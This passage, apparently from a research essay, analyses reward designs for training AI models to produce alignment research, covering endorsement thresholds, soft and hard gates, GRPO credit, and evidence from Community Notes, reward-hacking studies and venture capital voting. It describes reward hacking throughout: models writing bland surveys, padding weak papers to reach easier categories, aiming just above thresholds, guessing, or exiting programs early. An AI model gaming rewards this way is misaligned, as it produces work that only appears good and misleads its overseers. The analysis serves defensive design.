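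A deeper limitation is that the models used to select posts and to write, reject and delete notes are all directed at earning the label "helpful", and a note that barely earns it counts as much as an excellent one. X's rules for AI writers strengthen this incentive. Miller and colleagues explain that a writer's daily limit depends on its share of helpful notes minus its share of unhelpful ones. A writer can submit 50 notes a day when the difference is 10 percentage points and 500 when it is 20.

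A research system built this way would choose problems on which papers usually pass. It might also avoid specialised problems, such as one that only four people in the world can assess. The Community Writer similarly drops posts that too few people will see, because a note effectively needs ten ratings to be shown. User demand offsets this a little, since posts enter the feeds because people ask about them, and the main rejector is more lenient when demand is strong. Alignment schools could similarly publish lists of questions they want answered.

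### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 admits all five papers except the tract. Raising it to 0.6 also excludes the contested true result. The persuasive but wrong paper scores 0.70, so it passes at both thresholds. No threshold could admit the contested result and exclude the wrong paper, because the wrong paper has the higher score. A developer who wants to admit contested work will also admit some false work, and will need another way to catch it.

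These outcomes assume that the schools' averages are exact, but with five raters each they are not. In the example at the start of this section, the theorists' answers have a standard deviation of about 0.25. If individual ratings vary that much in every school, the chances of passing are roughly as follows:

| Paper | τ = 0.5, 5 raters per school | τ = 0.6, 5 raters per school | τ = 0.5, 20 raters per school | τ = 0.6, 20 raters per school |
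|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | over 99% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Solid result | 98% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Persuasive but wrong | 92% | 60% | over 99% | 92% |
| Contested true result | 65% | 27% | 81% | 18% |
| One-school tract | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

When panels are small, whether the contested result passes the threshold depends partly on chance. With five raters per school, it fails the lower threshold about a third of the time and passes the higher one about a quarter of the time.

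Taking the lowest average also makes the threshold stricter than it looks. Suppose all three schools would give a paper an average score of 0.60 if they had unlimited raters. Each school's measured average has an even chance of falling below 0.60, so the paper fails a threshold of 0.60 seven times out of eight. With a fourth school, it would fail 15 times out of 16. A developer who adds a school should therefore probably lower τ to keep the filter equally strict.

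A separate threshold for each topic could offset the penalty on disputed subjects. X already checks some notes by topic, but only to make passing harder. Community Notes' *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024) describes the method. The system sorts some posts into topics using lists of words such as "Messi" and "Ronaldo", and a classifier then sorts other posts. The system fits the rating formula again within each topic. Fitting each topic separately makes sense because two people who agree about politics may disagree about football. X then withholds a note if its topic intercept is below 0.25 or its topic factor is more than 0.5 from zero, provided at least five raters are on each side.

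Contested alignment work needs a lower threshold. A developer could set it at 0.5 for papers on whether findings carry over to stronger systems and 0.6 for everything else, and the contested result would pass. The developer could instead admit the top fifth of papers on each topic, ranked by bridging score. That would remove the penalty on disputed topics, but it would also admit a fifth of the papers on a topic where all of them were bad, so it would need a minimum score as well.

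Either way, a model would benefit from having its paper placed in the easier category. It could add a few paragraphs about future systems to a weak paper on lie detectors and submit it there. Someone other than the model therefore has to assign the topics, preferably people from more than one school.

### Rating the same work again

Anyone who sets a threshold must also decide when a verdict becomes final. X keeps recalculating a note's score after displaying it, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Notes about health and politics were more likely to disappear, while notes about science and the economy were less likely to. The notes that disappeared had lower scores and more polarised ratings.

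Displaying a note seems to have changed its ratings. New ratings rose by 39 percent when a note appeared. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable, while those who usually disagreed became less so. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the later ratings from those who usually disagreed, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised rating than because of poor quality.

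The evidence for polarisation is good, but chance could explain part of the 30 percent. X first displays a note when its score passes the threshold, and a score based on few ratings will sometimes pass by chance. Some of those notes would drop back below the threshold as more ratings arrived, even if nobody rated them out of hostility. The wait of at least 30 minutes is meant to reduce this effect.

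Whether a note appears also depends on who rates it. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, reran the algorithm with different sets of raters and found that a note's appearance often depended on a few dozen very active users. Columbia Journalism Review reported that one note lost its status about a day after a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to rate it down. X limits such reversals by locking a note's status after two weeks.

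Revising ratings later matters more in alignment research than in fact-checking, because someone may try to replicate a persuasive but wrong paper a year later and find the error. Locking the ratings permanently after two weeks would preserve the mistake. A developer could instead ask a fresh panel to rate a sample of papers again after six or twelve months, and let anyone trigger an earlier review by presenting new evidence. The model will already have learned from the original reward by then, but the corrected ratings can improve the reward model for the next round of training.

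### Crowding just above the bar

The filter gives no extra reward for soundness beyond the threshold. If a second score rewards importance, the model does best by making bolder claims until the least convinced school is only just willing to pass the paper. Many papers could end up with bridging scores barely above τ.

Real raters' scores vary, so a cautious writer would aim above the 0.5 threshold. With five raters in the strictest school, a paper needs a true average of about 0.68 in that school to have a 95 percent chance of clearing the threshold, even if the other schools are sure to approve. But a typical reward model gives the same draft the same score every time, so the model being trained can learn to stop improving a paper once it scores 0.51. Nearly half of those papers would fail when real experts rated them, and more would fail if the trained model had found drafts that the reward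 model overrates.

Training with a higher threshold than the experts will later apply would not solve the problem here. A training threshold of 0.68 would exclude the contested true result, at 0.55, and still admit the persuasive but wrong paper, at 0.70.

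## How a threshold changes what the model learns

A threshold also affects how much the model learns from each draft, including drafts that fall well short of it, because training compares each draft with the rest of its group. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematical problems.

Groups often contain eight drafts, and each draft gets a credit:

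credit = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Positive credit makes a draft more likely and negative credit makes it less likely, with a cap on how far one update can move the model.

Suppose a draft's reward is its quality score if it reaches the endorsement threshold and zero otherwise. Two of eight drafts pass. They are the persuasive but wrong paper, with a quality score of 0.55, and the contested true result, with 0.95. Across all eight drafts, the mean reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.34.

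| Draft | Reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the six that fail | 0 | −0.55 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.55 | +1.07 |
| Contested true result | 0.95 | +2.24 |

The contested result gets about twice the credit of the false paper, but training makes both more likely because the six failures lower the average. The false paper's credit turns negative only when the model writes fewer failures. In a group with four copies of each paper and no failures, the contested results get +1 and the false papers get −1.

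The six failing drafts all get a credit of −0.55, whether their bridging scores were 0.49 or 0.05. If all eight drafts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

If exactly one draft in a group passes, it gets a credit of +2.65 whatever its quality, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward. A dull survey that is the only draft to pass would therefore get more credit than the contested result did above. Quality affects the credits only when at least two drafts in a group pass.

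The division causes a different problem when every draft passes. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) consider eight correct answers, one of which scores lower than the rest on a secondary reward, such as one for brevity. That answer gets the same penalty whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.5. By their calculation, the penalty is larger than a wrong answer would get in a group split evenly between right and wrong. In an endorsement filter, eight passing drafts of nearly equal quality could get large credits based on little more than noise in the reward model. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, so small differences in score produce only small differences in credit.

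Leng and colleagues propose another remedy, which adjusts the credits from a secondary reward so that they never reverse the order set by the main one. Using it here would be a mistake. If endorsement were the main reward, the survey's credit for quality could never be lower than the contested result's, because more schools endorse the survey, and the preference for bland work would return.

### Adding endorsement or multiplying by it

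A developer can combine the bridging score B with a quality score q in several ways. For simplicity, let q be the highest quality score that any school gives. Three possible rules are:

- **Weighted sum:** reward = 0.5B + 0.5q
- **Hard gate:** reward = q if B ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise
- **Soft gate:** reward = q / (1 + exp(−(B − 0.5) / 0.1))

The soft gate multiplies quality by a factor that rises smoothly with endorsement. The factor is 0.03 for the one-school tract, 0.5 for a paper exactly at the threshold and 0.98 for the survey. The five papers would earn:

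| Paper | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| Solid result | 0.675 | 0.600 | 0.554 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.625 | 0.550 | 0.484 |
| Contested true result | 0.750 | 0.950 | 0.591 |
| One-school tract | 0.565 | 0 | 0.029 |

All three rules rank the contested result first. The problem with the sum is that the tract earns almost as much as the survey, because one school's enthusiasm makes up for rejection by the other two. Giving endorsement more weight doesn't fix the sum. With 70 percent on endorsement and 30 percent on quality, the tract falls to 0.40, but the survey rises to 0.72 and takes first place.

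Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ran into the same weakness when they tried to stop language models from writing needlessly long answers. When they added a length term to the reward, the model quickly shortened its answers and got worse at the task, at every weight they tried. They then multiplied the task reward by a factor that falls as the answer gets longer. Under that rule, a short wrong answer gains nothing because its task reward is zero.

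Multiplying the reward by the length factor worked well in their test with a reward model, which gives graded scores much as an endorsement predictor would. Ordinary training doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. With the length factor, the average was 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score was slightly higher, at 92.8 against 90.6.

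Li, Lou and colleagues also tried a hard threshold, applying the length penalty only to answers that the reward model scored above τ. Every threshold they tested gave worse results than training with no length control, and the answers became too short. They blame the sudden jump in the reward. This is direct evidence against hard thresholds on graded scores, but weaker evidence against an endorsement threshold, because crossing an endorsement threshold always raises the reward. In their experiment, crossing τ switched on a penalty, so an answer just above it could get a lower reward than one just below.

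A soft gate can also be too lenient. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe a soft gate used to train SearchLLM, which answers search queries on the Chinese social app RedNote. They multiply a geometric mean of scores for essentials such as factual grounding by a weighted average of scores for qualities such as conciseness. A small constant keeps a score of zero from making the calculation unstable. In a live test, SearchLLM cut the rate of repeat searches by 2.81 percent compared with the previous system. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

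A geometric mean of the three schools' endorsements would filter too weakly for alignment research. The tract's factor would be 0.31, giving it a reward of 0.30, more than the survey's 0.27. The soft gate in the table avoids this by using the lowest endorsement and rising steeply near the threshold.

Variation in human panels' scores already softens a hard gate. With five raters per school, the contested result has a 65 percent chance of passing a threshold of 0.5, so its average reward is 0.62, still slightly above the solid result's 0.59. At a threshold of 0.6, its average reward falls to 0.26, below the survey's 0.30.

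This smoothing disappears when a reward model with fixed scores replaces the panel. The developer could restore it by having the reward model predict the probability that a real panel would pass the draft, then multiplying that probability by quality. The raters' inconsistency would then determine how soft the gate is, so the developer wouldn't have to choose the 0.1 in the formula.

### When the easier reward takes over

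The table assumes that the model can reliably write any of the five papers. In practice, a survey is easy to write, but an attempt at an important result usually fails. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses what GRPO does when one reward is easier to earn than another.

The mathematical model has two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and three actions. The safe action always earns the easy reward, and with probability η it earns the hard one too. The ambitious action earns both with the same probability η. If it doesn't earn both, it earns only the hard reward with probability ρ and nothing otherwise. The third action never earns anything.

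Li, Woo and colleagues prove that if a rule treats the two rewards alike and pays more for one success than for none, training ends with the model always choosing the safe action. It does so from any starting point, even if the model first prefers the ambitious action, provided η and ρ are both below 1. The reason is that the safe action's average reward is higher by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (reward for one success − reward for none)

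The proof follows the average GRPO update and ignores random differences between groups.

For alignment research, endorsement is plausibly the easy reward and quality the hard one. Let the safe action be writing a survey and the ambitious action be attempting an important result. If η is 0.2 and ρ is 0.3, the average rewards are:

| Rule | Safe | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Half for endorsement, half for quality | 0.60 | 0.32 |
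| Endorsement alone | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Quality, but only if endorsed | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Half for quality, the other half if also endorsed | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The sum favours surveys by a wide margin, even though it ranked the contested result first among finished papers. This is because a failed attempt gets no reward and a survey never fails. A threshold with no quality score is even worse.

Li, Woo and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics. The model earned the hard reward for a correct answer and the easy reward for using fewer than 200 tokens. They measured the share of problems the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

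| Training reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Half correctness, half brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With the summed reward, the model stopped reasoning and guessed. A smaller model trained the same way was asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. It replied with only a boxed "1", but the correct answer is 4. Short correct solutions existed, but guessing was an easier way to keep answers short. In programming tasks, a reward for finishing within three milliseconds produced programs that exited immediately without solving anything.

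Reducing the weight on the easy reward did not work reliably. When Li, Woo and colleagues gave correctness 90 percent of the weight and brevity 10 percent, Qwen3-4B still solved only 21.3 percent of the problems. This is partly because of GRPO's division. If a group of eight contains no correct answers and four short ones, the short answers get +1 and the others −1, whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001. Quality scores for research are graded, so the weight would have no effect at all only when every draft is equally valuable. But it would have almost no effect whenever all the drafts are mediocre, which is likely to be common early in training.

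Constraints are an older alternative to fixed weights. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) adjusts the weights during training to keep each reward within a set limit. Li, Woo and colleagues adapted the idea by requiring at least half of the answers to be short. Once the model met that target, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps. The final model still solved only 22.2 percent of the problems, presumably because by then it had stopped writing the longer solutions that correctness alone could have reinforced. A constraint on the average would also suit endorsement badly, since a model could meet it by writing surveys half the time and tracts the other half.

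*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book by Verma (2026), reports a similar failure in a model that answers questions by searching. Verma added several rewards for good habits, such as basing the answer on retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches, to a reward for correctness. The total reward stayed at about 0.50 while accuracy on separate test questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Verma then multiplied the rewards for good habits by a factor that rose smoothly with correctness, and the model stopped gaining reward from good habits at the expense of right answers. The experiments were small, using one or a few graphics processors, but the failure matches what Li, Woo and colleagues found.

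### Paying only for both

The successful gates in these experiments are the reverse of an endorsement filter. Li, Woo and colleagues used the hard reward as the gate and added the easy reward only when the gate opened. Copying them would mean rewarding quality first and adding a bonus for endorsement, as in the last row of the table of average rewards. They prove that this rule leads to the ambitious action whenever that action has some chance of success on its own. Here, success on its own means quality without endorsement, which the one-school tract has. The tract would therefore receive half of the maximum reward, which the filter is meant to prevent.

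An endorsement filter rewards quality only when the schools also endorse the work. In the two-action model, this removes the advantage of surveys without giving one to ambitious work, because both actions have the same chance of earning both rewards and so each earns 0.20. Graded quality scores can give ambitious work an advantage, since an important result that passes earns far more than a survey that passes.

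If the two rewards never coincide, η is zero and both actions always earn zero reward, so training does not favor surveys or anything else. This could happen on a question where every important claim is unacceptable to at least one school.

Li, Woo and colleagues also tested a rule that rewarded only answers that were both correct and short. It failed almost as badly as the sum, with Qwen3-4B solving 21.9 percent of the problems. Even the share of answers that were both correct and short was lower, at 20.5 percent compared with 33.2 percent under the gate that gave long correct answers half the reward. Blind guesses were occasionally right and so received some reward, while long correct solutions received none. The model learned to guess before it could learn to shorten real solutions.

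A filter could fail in the same way if the model finds a kind of paper that is easy to write, always passes, and occasionally gets a high rating. A short, bold conjecture that states all its assumptions might be such a paper, because no school could call it unsound and one of them would occasionally be impressed. A developer should therefore check what kinds of papers are earning the reward, as well as how many.

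The result was different in a test where the two rewards rarely coincided. The easy reward was for giving a negative number as the answer, which was correct for only about 5 percent of the problems. When only answers that were both correct and negative were rewarded, the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 38.7 percent of the problems, compared with 48.1 percent when it trained on correctness alone. It had learned from the few problems where it could earn the reward. The larger Qwen3-4B solved only 5.1 percent and gave negative answers most of the time. Rewarding a model only when it meets both criteria can therefore slow learning or teach the wrong behavior, and the outcome may differ between two sizes of the same model.

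### When almost nothing passes

The model learns nothing from a group of eight drafts if all eight fail, and this happens more often when fewer drafts pass. If one draft in five passes, all eight fail in 17 percent of groups. At one in ten, the figure is 43 percent, and at one in a hundred it is 92 percent. Larger groups help, but at the one-in-a-hundred rate, 53 percent of groups of 64 would still contain no pass.

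Verma describes an extreme case in which a model trained on a task far beyond its ability earned exactly zero reward for 156 steps, so it had no successes to reinforce. That run used an ordinary right-or-wrong reward with no separate gate, but Verma warns that a gate that is almost always shut would cause the same problem.

A model can still learn when its reward is usually zero. In another run, a larger model trained on competition mathematics got zero reward in about 70 percent of steps, and Verma almost stopped the run. But the average reward in the other steps was 0.48, and the model was learning from them. The average reward alone doesn't show whether a model is learning slowly or not at all, so Verma recommends recording the share of groups in which every draft gets the same score. For a filter, it would also help to count groups where every draft failed separately from groups where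 every draft passed.

Verma suggests three remedies for a gate that rarely opens: a warm start, partial credit and a curriculum.

A warm start trains the model to imitate good examples before GRPO begins. For an endorsement filter, these would be papers that all the schools accept, and surveys are the easiest to collect. A model trained mostly on surveys might write an important, contested paper only once in a thousand drafts. More than 99 percent of groups would then contain none, so GRPO would rarely have one to reinforce. If the model wrote one in every twenty drafts, about a third of groups would contain at least one. The examples should include plenty of contested papers that passed, even if someone has to search for them.

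Partial credit gives failing drafts a small reward for getting closer to the threshold. This could be a tenth of their bridging score, or at most 0.05 when τ is 0.5. It hardly matters in a group where other drafts pass with rewards of 0.55 and 0.95, but when every draft fails, GRPO's normalization magnifies the small differences. If a group has two drafts at each of the bridging scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their normalized credits run from −1.34 to +1.34, and they would be the same if the partial credit were a thousandth of the score.

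Partial credit gives the model a direction, but only towards endorsement. The model can get closer to the threshold by deleting a claim that one school disputes, as it could when endorsement was the whole reward. The developer should remove the partial credit once a reasonable share of drafts passes. Verma also warns that partial credit gives the model more ways to raise its reward without doing better work.

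A curriculum starts with easier tasks and moves on to harder ones. The developer could instead keep the tasks the same and gradually raise τ, though no published experiment seems to have tested this on endorsement. If the developer sets τ so that a quarter of drafts pass, only 10 percent of groups contain no pass. Starting too low is dangerous because, with τ at 0.1, the one-school tract would pass and earn 0.98, the highest reward of the five papers, and the model would begin by learning to write tracts. The developer also has to stop raising τ before it excludes the contested result at 0.55.

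Starting with easier questions may be safer. The threshold could stay at 0.5 while the model first works on topics where the schools mostly agree, such as whether an experiment supports a narrow claim about a current model. The model might learn to prefer these early topics, but it can't act on that preference if the developer assigns the questions.

A developer can also discard every group in which all drafts score the same and generate another, so that every update is useful. If one draft in a hundred passes, it takes an average of about 13 groups of eight to get a group with a pass. Scoring that many drafts is practical for a reward model, but not for alignment researchers.

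### A prediction in place of a fact

In the mathematics and programming experiments, the main reward was for correctness, which a computer could check. Training can't make a wrong answer right, so a gate based on correctness stays reliable however much the model is optimized. An endorsement gate would depend on a reward model's prediction of how three schools would rate a draft. Training can find drafts that the reward model overrates, and a hard gate gives a large reward for errors that lift a draft over the threshold.

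Suppose a draft has a quality score of 0.95 and a true bridging score of 0.49, but the reward model predicts a bridging score of 0.51. Under the hard gate, that error of 0.02 raises the reward from 0 to 0.95. Under the soft gate it adds about 0.05, and under the weighted sum it adds 0.01. For a draft far below the threshold, the hard gate is the safest of the three, because raising the predicted bridging score from 0.15 to 0.25 would not increase the reward. The soft gate and the weighted sum would each add about 0.05, which would encourage the model to keep raising the predicted score.

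False passes do the most damage when real ones are rare. Suppose one draft in a hundred deserves to pass. If the reward model passes every such draft but also passes one in a hundred of the others by mistake, about half of all passes will be false. Most of these false passes would be the only pass in their group, so each would get the largest possible credit, +2.65.

Leng and colleagues provide some evidence that what works for mathematics doesn't always work for tasks graded by a judge. They trained a model on several kinds of task at once, with extra rewards that counted in full only if the main score was at least one half. Removing the extra rewards raised the model's mathematics results by 7.9 points but lowered its writing results by 5.3 points. Another language model had judged each piece of writing against a list of criteria. Alignment research is more like the writing task, so the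 best rule for mathematics may not be the best one for alignment research.

SearchLLM is a closer comparison, because language models supply some of the scores that control its gate. Wu and colleagues calibrate those models against two groups of human experts, one that sees only the query and the answer and one that also sees the scoring model's reasoning. Senior experts settle disagreements between the groups. A new version of the scoring system must do at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test cases before it goes into use. However, these experts were judging matters such as factual grounding, and they presumably agreed far more often than alignment schools agree about whether a conclusion follows.

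Blind rating would be useful for an endorsement gate too, since a persuasive explanation from the reward model could sway the experts checking it. The checking would also have to continue throughout training, as it did in Ye and Benton's experiment. With a hard gate, experts should first read the drafts that the reward model scores just above τ and any draft that was the only one in its group to pass, because mistakes about those drafts affect training most.

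## Ranking the work that passes by each school's own quality score

A threshold alone pays as much for an easy survey as for an important result, so the developer needs a second score, S, to rank the papers that reach the threshold of 0.5. The schools' quality scores, q_k, are the obvious material for S, but someone has to decide how to combine them. There are four simple candidates:

- **Mean:** S = (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_K) / K
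- **Highest:** S = max(q_1, q_2, …, q_K), so that one school can champion a paper
- **Lowest:** S = min(q_1, q_2, …, q_K)
- **Home school:** S = q_h, where h is the school whose question the paper addresses

| Paper | Mean | Highest | Lowest | Home school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Solid result | 0.583 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.517 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
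| Contested true result | 0.550 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 or 0.10 |
| One-school tract, if there were no filter | 0.377 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that science agencies typically rely on a simple average of reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores. In the example, the theorists' score of 0.10 pulls the contested result down to second place, just behind the solid one. If the theorists split into two schools that both rated papers as the single school does now, the contested result's mean would fall to 0.44, below the persuasive but wrong paper's 0.51.

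Ranking by the lowest score is worse. It restores the veto over value that the filter took from the theorists, and it puts the contested result last of the four papers that pass. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) shows how much such a rule can exclude, using the records of a large American startup accelerator, a programme that invests in young companies and trains them. Its judges often disagreed, with a standard deviation of about 17 points out of 100 between their scores for the same company. If the accelerator had screened applicants by their lowest score instead of their average, almost half of the 120 companies it eventually backed might not have reached the first interview.

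The home-school rule relies on the school that knows a paper's subject best, but it isn't always clear which school that is. The contested result reports experiments on current models, which the empirical school studies, and draws a conclusion about much stronger models, which the theorists study. It scores 0.95 or 0.10 depending on which school judges it. A model would soon learn to present its papers as answers to the most generous school's questions.

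Experts can also misjudge work close to their own, in either direction. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which scientists gave lower scores to proposals in areas they knew better. At the accelerator, judges working alone scored companies 8 to 11 percent higher when the founders shared their gender, ethnicity or university. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) is a registered trial that randomly assigns proposals to reviewers with closely or distantly related expertise, to test how this affects their predictions.

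Ranking by the highest score is the only one of the four rules that clearly puts the contested result first wherever it is assigned. This rule works only with the filter, because otherwise the tract would win with 0.98.

Ranking by the highest score ignores how many schools value a paper. A paper rated 0.95 by one school and 0.10 by the other two would rank above a paper that all three rate 0.90. Averaging the highest score with the mean corrects this, giving the two papers 0.67 and 0.90. Among the original papers, the contested result still ranks first, with 0.75 against 0.59 for the solid result. It stays first as long as the highest score has more than about 9 percent of the weight.

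### Meta's combined score

Meta's version of Community Notes, announced in 2025, also scores value and agreement separately. Its "helpfulness" measure counts the "helpful" ratings a note receives from people who have rated enough notes before. Its "consensus" measure depends on whether those people have disagreed in the past. Meta combines the two into a "Helpful Consensus" score and publishes the note if that score exceeds a threshold and the note breaks none of Meta's other rules.

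An endorsement filter applies the threshold first, to agreement alone. Meta applies it last, to a combined score, and hasn't published the formula for combining the two measures, so it's hard to say how different the results would be. If the formula is an equal-weight sum, it has the weakness described earlier, and the tract would score 0.565 and pass a threshold of 0.5. If Meta multiplies the two measures, the tract would score only 0.15.

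### Champions in venture capital

Venture capital firms often let one partner champion an investment. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed the largest American firms, and 35 responded. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60 percent let a single partner go ahead whatever the others think, and another 30 percent do so unless someone vetoes the deal. The second rule is close to combining an endorsement filter with the highest quality score. For later investments, the same firms mostly switch to majority or unanimous votes.

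Malenko and colleagues explain the difference by the importance of rare, enormous successes. About half of the financing rounds in their data returned nothing, but the top 1 percent of seed rounds returned roughly 125 times the investment or more. Their model treats a company's value as the sum of many characteristics, such as its technology, its market and its managers:

V = θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_M

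Each partner can judge one characteristic of a company. If the characteristics have heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are rare but common enough to matter, a company with a huge total usually has one extraordinary characteristic and many mediocre ones. Most partners then see nothing special in the best company, and a majority vote may well reject it. If the tails are thin, as in a normal distribution, the best companies tend to be very good in many ways, and a majority can recognise them.

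Malenko and colleagues illustrate this with a committee of five partners that makes 25 investments. The chance that at least one investment returns more than ten times its cost is 56 percent if one vote is enough, 20 percent under majority rule and 15 percent under unanimity. They acknowledge that the example exaggerates the differences by assuming the partners' judgements are independent. In 2024 the *Journal of Finance* accepted a version of the paper, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues' *Catching outliers*, which keeps the main conclusion that a champion rule is best when project values are sufficiently heavy-tailed and that more consensus is better otherwise.

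The model also assumes that the partners want the same thing. If each partner cares mostly about the characteristic they judge, they push through poor projects that do well on it, and a rule requiring more votes works better. This is a serious problem for alignment research because schools, unlike partners who share a firm's profits, have no comparable reason to care about each other's questions.

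Another result in the 2020 paper supports keeping the filter. When projects can be disastrously bad, unanimity is the only voting rule in the model certain to reject the worst ones, because a single partner who sees the fatal flaw can stop them. Alignment research plausibly has extreme outcomes in both directions, since one important result could be worth more than many ordinary papers and one false assurance that a system is safe could do great damage. This is a reason to require every school's endorsement for soundness but only one school's enthusiasm for value. However, Malenko and colleagues did not analyse that combination, and the guarantee depends on some partner seeing the flaw, while most reviewers in every school miss the error in the persuasive but wrong paper.

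The accelerator chose companies by their average score after the second interview, and its records allow a rough test on real companies. Fitzgerald and Ray compared 48 companies that the accelerator chose but a highest-score rule would have rejected with 63 that it rejected but that rule would have chosen. The companies picked by average score were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business. But among the 79 companies with a known later valuation, those picked by average score were worth roughly a third less, which is some evidence that champions find bigger winners.

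The estimate for valuations is imprecise and excludes companies without a later valuation. Only the companies picked by average score received the accelerator's money and training, which could explain why more of them survived. That help seems less likely to explain their lower valuations.

Changing a voting rule can also change how people vote. The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson began approving investments on a single vote because it had missed many companies that later succeeded. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) warns that a new threshold may not have the intended effect. One possible reason, from the model of Malenko and colleagues, is that partners become more cautious about voting yes when one vote is enough, because the investment can go ahead even if everyone else saw nothing good in it. Alignment experts who share the developer's aims might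 similarly save high scores for exceptional papers, while experts who mainly want to promote their own school would have an incentive to give high scores more freely.

### When one school rates everything highly

Taking the highest score makes sense only if a 0.9 means about the same in every school. Suppose the interpretability researchers add 0.40 to all their scores. They now give the survey 0.70, the persuasive but wrong paper 0.90, and both the solid and the contested result 1.00. These are the highest scores for all four papers, so the interpretability school determines the whole ranking, and the contested result no longer leads but ties with the solid one.

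Random variation in the ratings causes a milder version of the same problem, because taking the maximum favours whichever school happened to overrate the paper. If each school has five raters and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, a paper that all three schools would rate 0.60 with unlimited raters gets a highest score of nearly 0.70 on average. If reward models predict the schools' scores, the model being trained has to find a weakness in only one reward model.

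One remedy for generosity is to rank papers within each school. Each school's favourite among the papers that passed gets 1, its least favourite gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them:

| Paper | Empirical | Interpretability | Theory | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Solid result | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
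| Contested true result | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 1 |

Adding 0.40 to every score no longer helps a school, because it doesn't change the order. But ranking also discards how highly a school rated each paper. The theorists have to put something first, so their lukewarm 0.55 for the solid result counts as much as the empirical school's 0.95 for the contested one, and the two papers tie.

The ranking also has to come after the filter. If the tract were still on the list, it would take first place in the empirical school, which would lower the contested result's best rank to 0.88, and the solid result would win outright.

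Standardising the scores preserves more information. The developer subtracts each school's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, which corrects for schools that score generously or use only part of the scale. The highest standardised scores are 1.51 for the contested result, 1.05 for the solid one, 0.77 for the wrong paper and −0.35 for the survey. A paper that fails the filter, such as the tract, gets 0, so the developer would have to add a constant to keep the survey from earning less. It would also be better to calculate the means and standard deviations from a large fixed set of papers, because otherwise the best paper in a bad batch would look as valuable as the best in a good batch.

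The developer could also give each school a fixed share of the total reward, say one point, and divide it among the passing papers in proportion to that school's scores. A school gains nothing by being generous, because adding the same amount to every score only spreads its point more evenly. But the contested result now earns less than the wrong paper. The totals are 0.93 for the solid result, 0.82 for the wrong paper, 0.76 for the contested result and 0.48 for the survey. Adding the shares works much like averaging, so the theorists' low score again hurts the contested result.

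The result is better if each school must give its whole point to its favourite, or split it between tied favourites. The empirical school chooses the contested result, the theorists choose the solid one, and the interpretability school likes both equally, so it gives each half a point. Those two papers get 1.5 points each, and the survey and the wrong paper get nothing.

### Golden tickets

Some research funders already give reviewers a limited number of votes like this. A golden ticket, or wildcard, lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has offered one in its Villum Experiment programme since 2017. Its review form (Villum Fonden, 2022) reserves this "decisive vote" for truly extraordinary applications and allows each reviewer at most one, so a generous reviewer has no more influence than a strict one.

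A golden ticket doesn't require a paper to be sound, so an enthusiastic empirical researcher could use one on the tract. In the design considered here, each school could use its ticket only on papers that every school had endorsed.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) concludes that the available evidence doesn't show whether overrides such as golden tickets improve research outcomes. It notes that the published study of Villum's scheme used interviews and surveys about how grantees perceived risk. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its 2027 budget request. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, expects a quantitative evaluation to take many years, because wildcards change the outcome for only a few proposals. An AI developer could compare the rules on thousands of generated papers much faster, but would still have to wait to find out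 which papers mattered.

### Scoring before or after discussion

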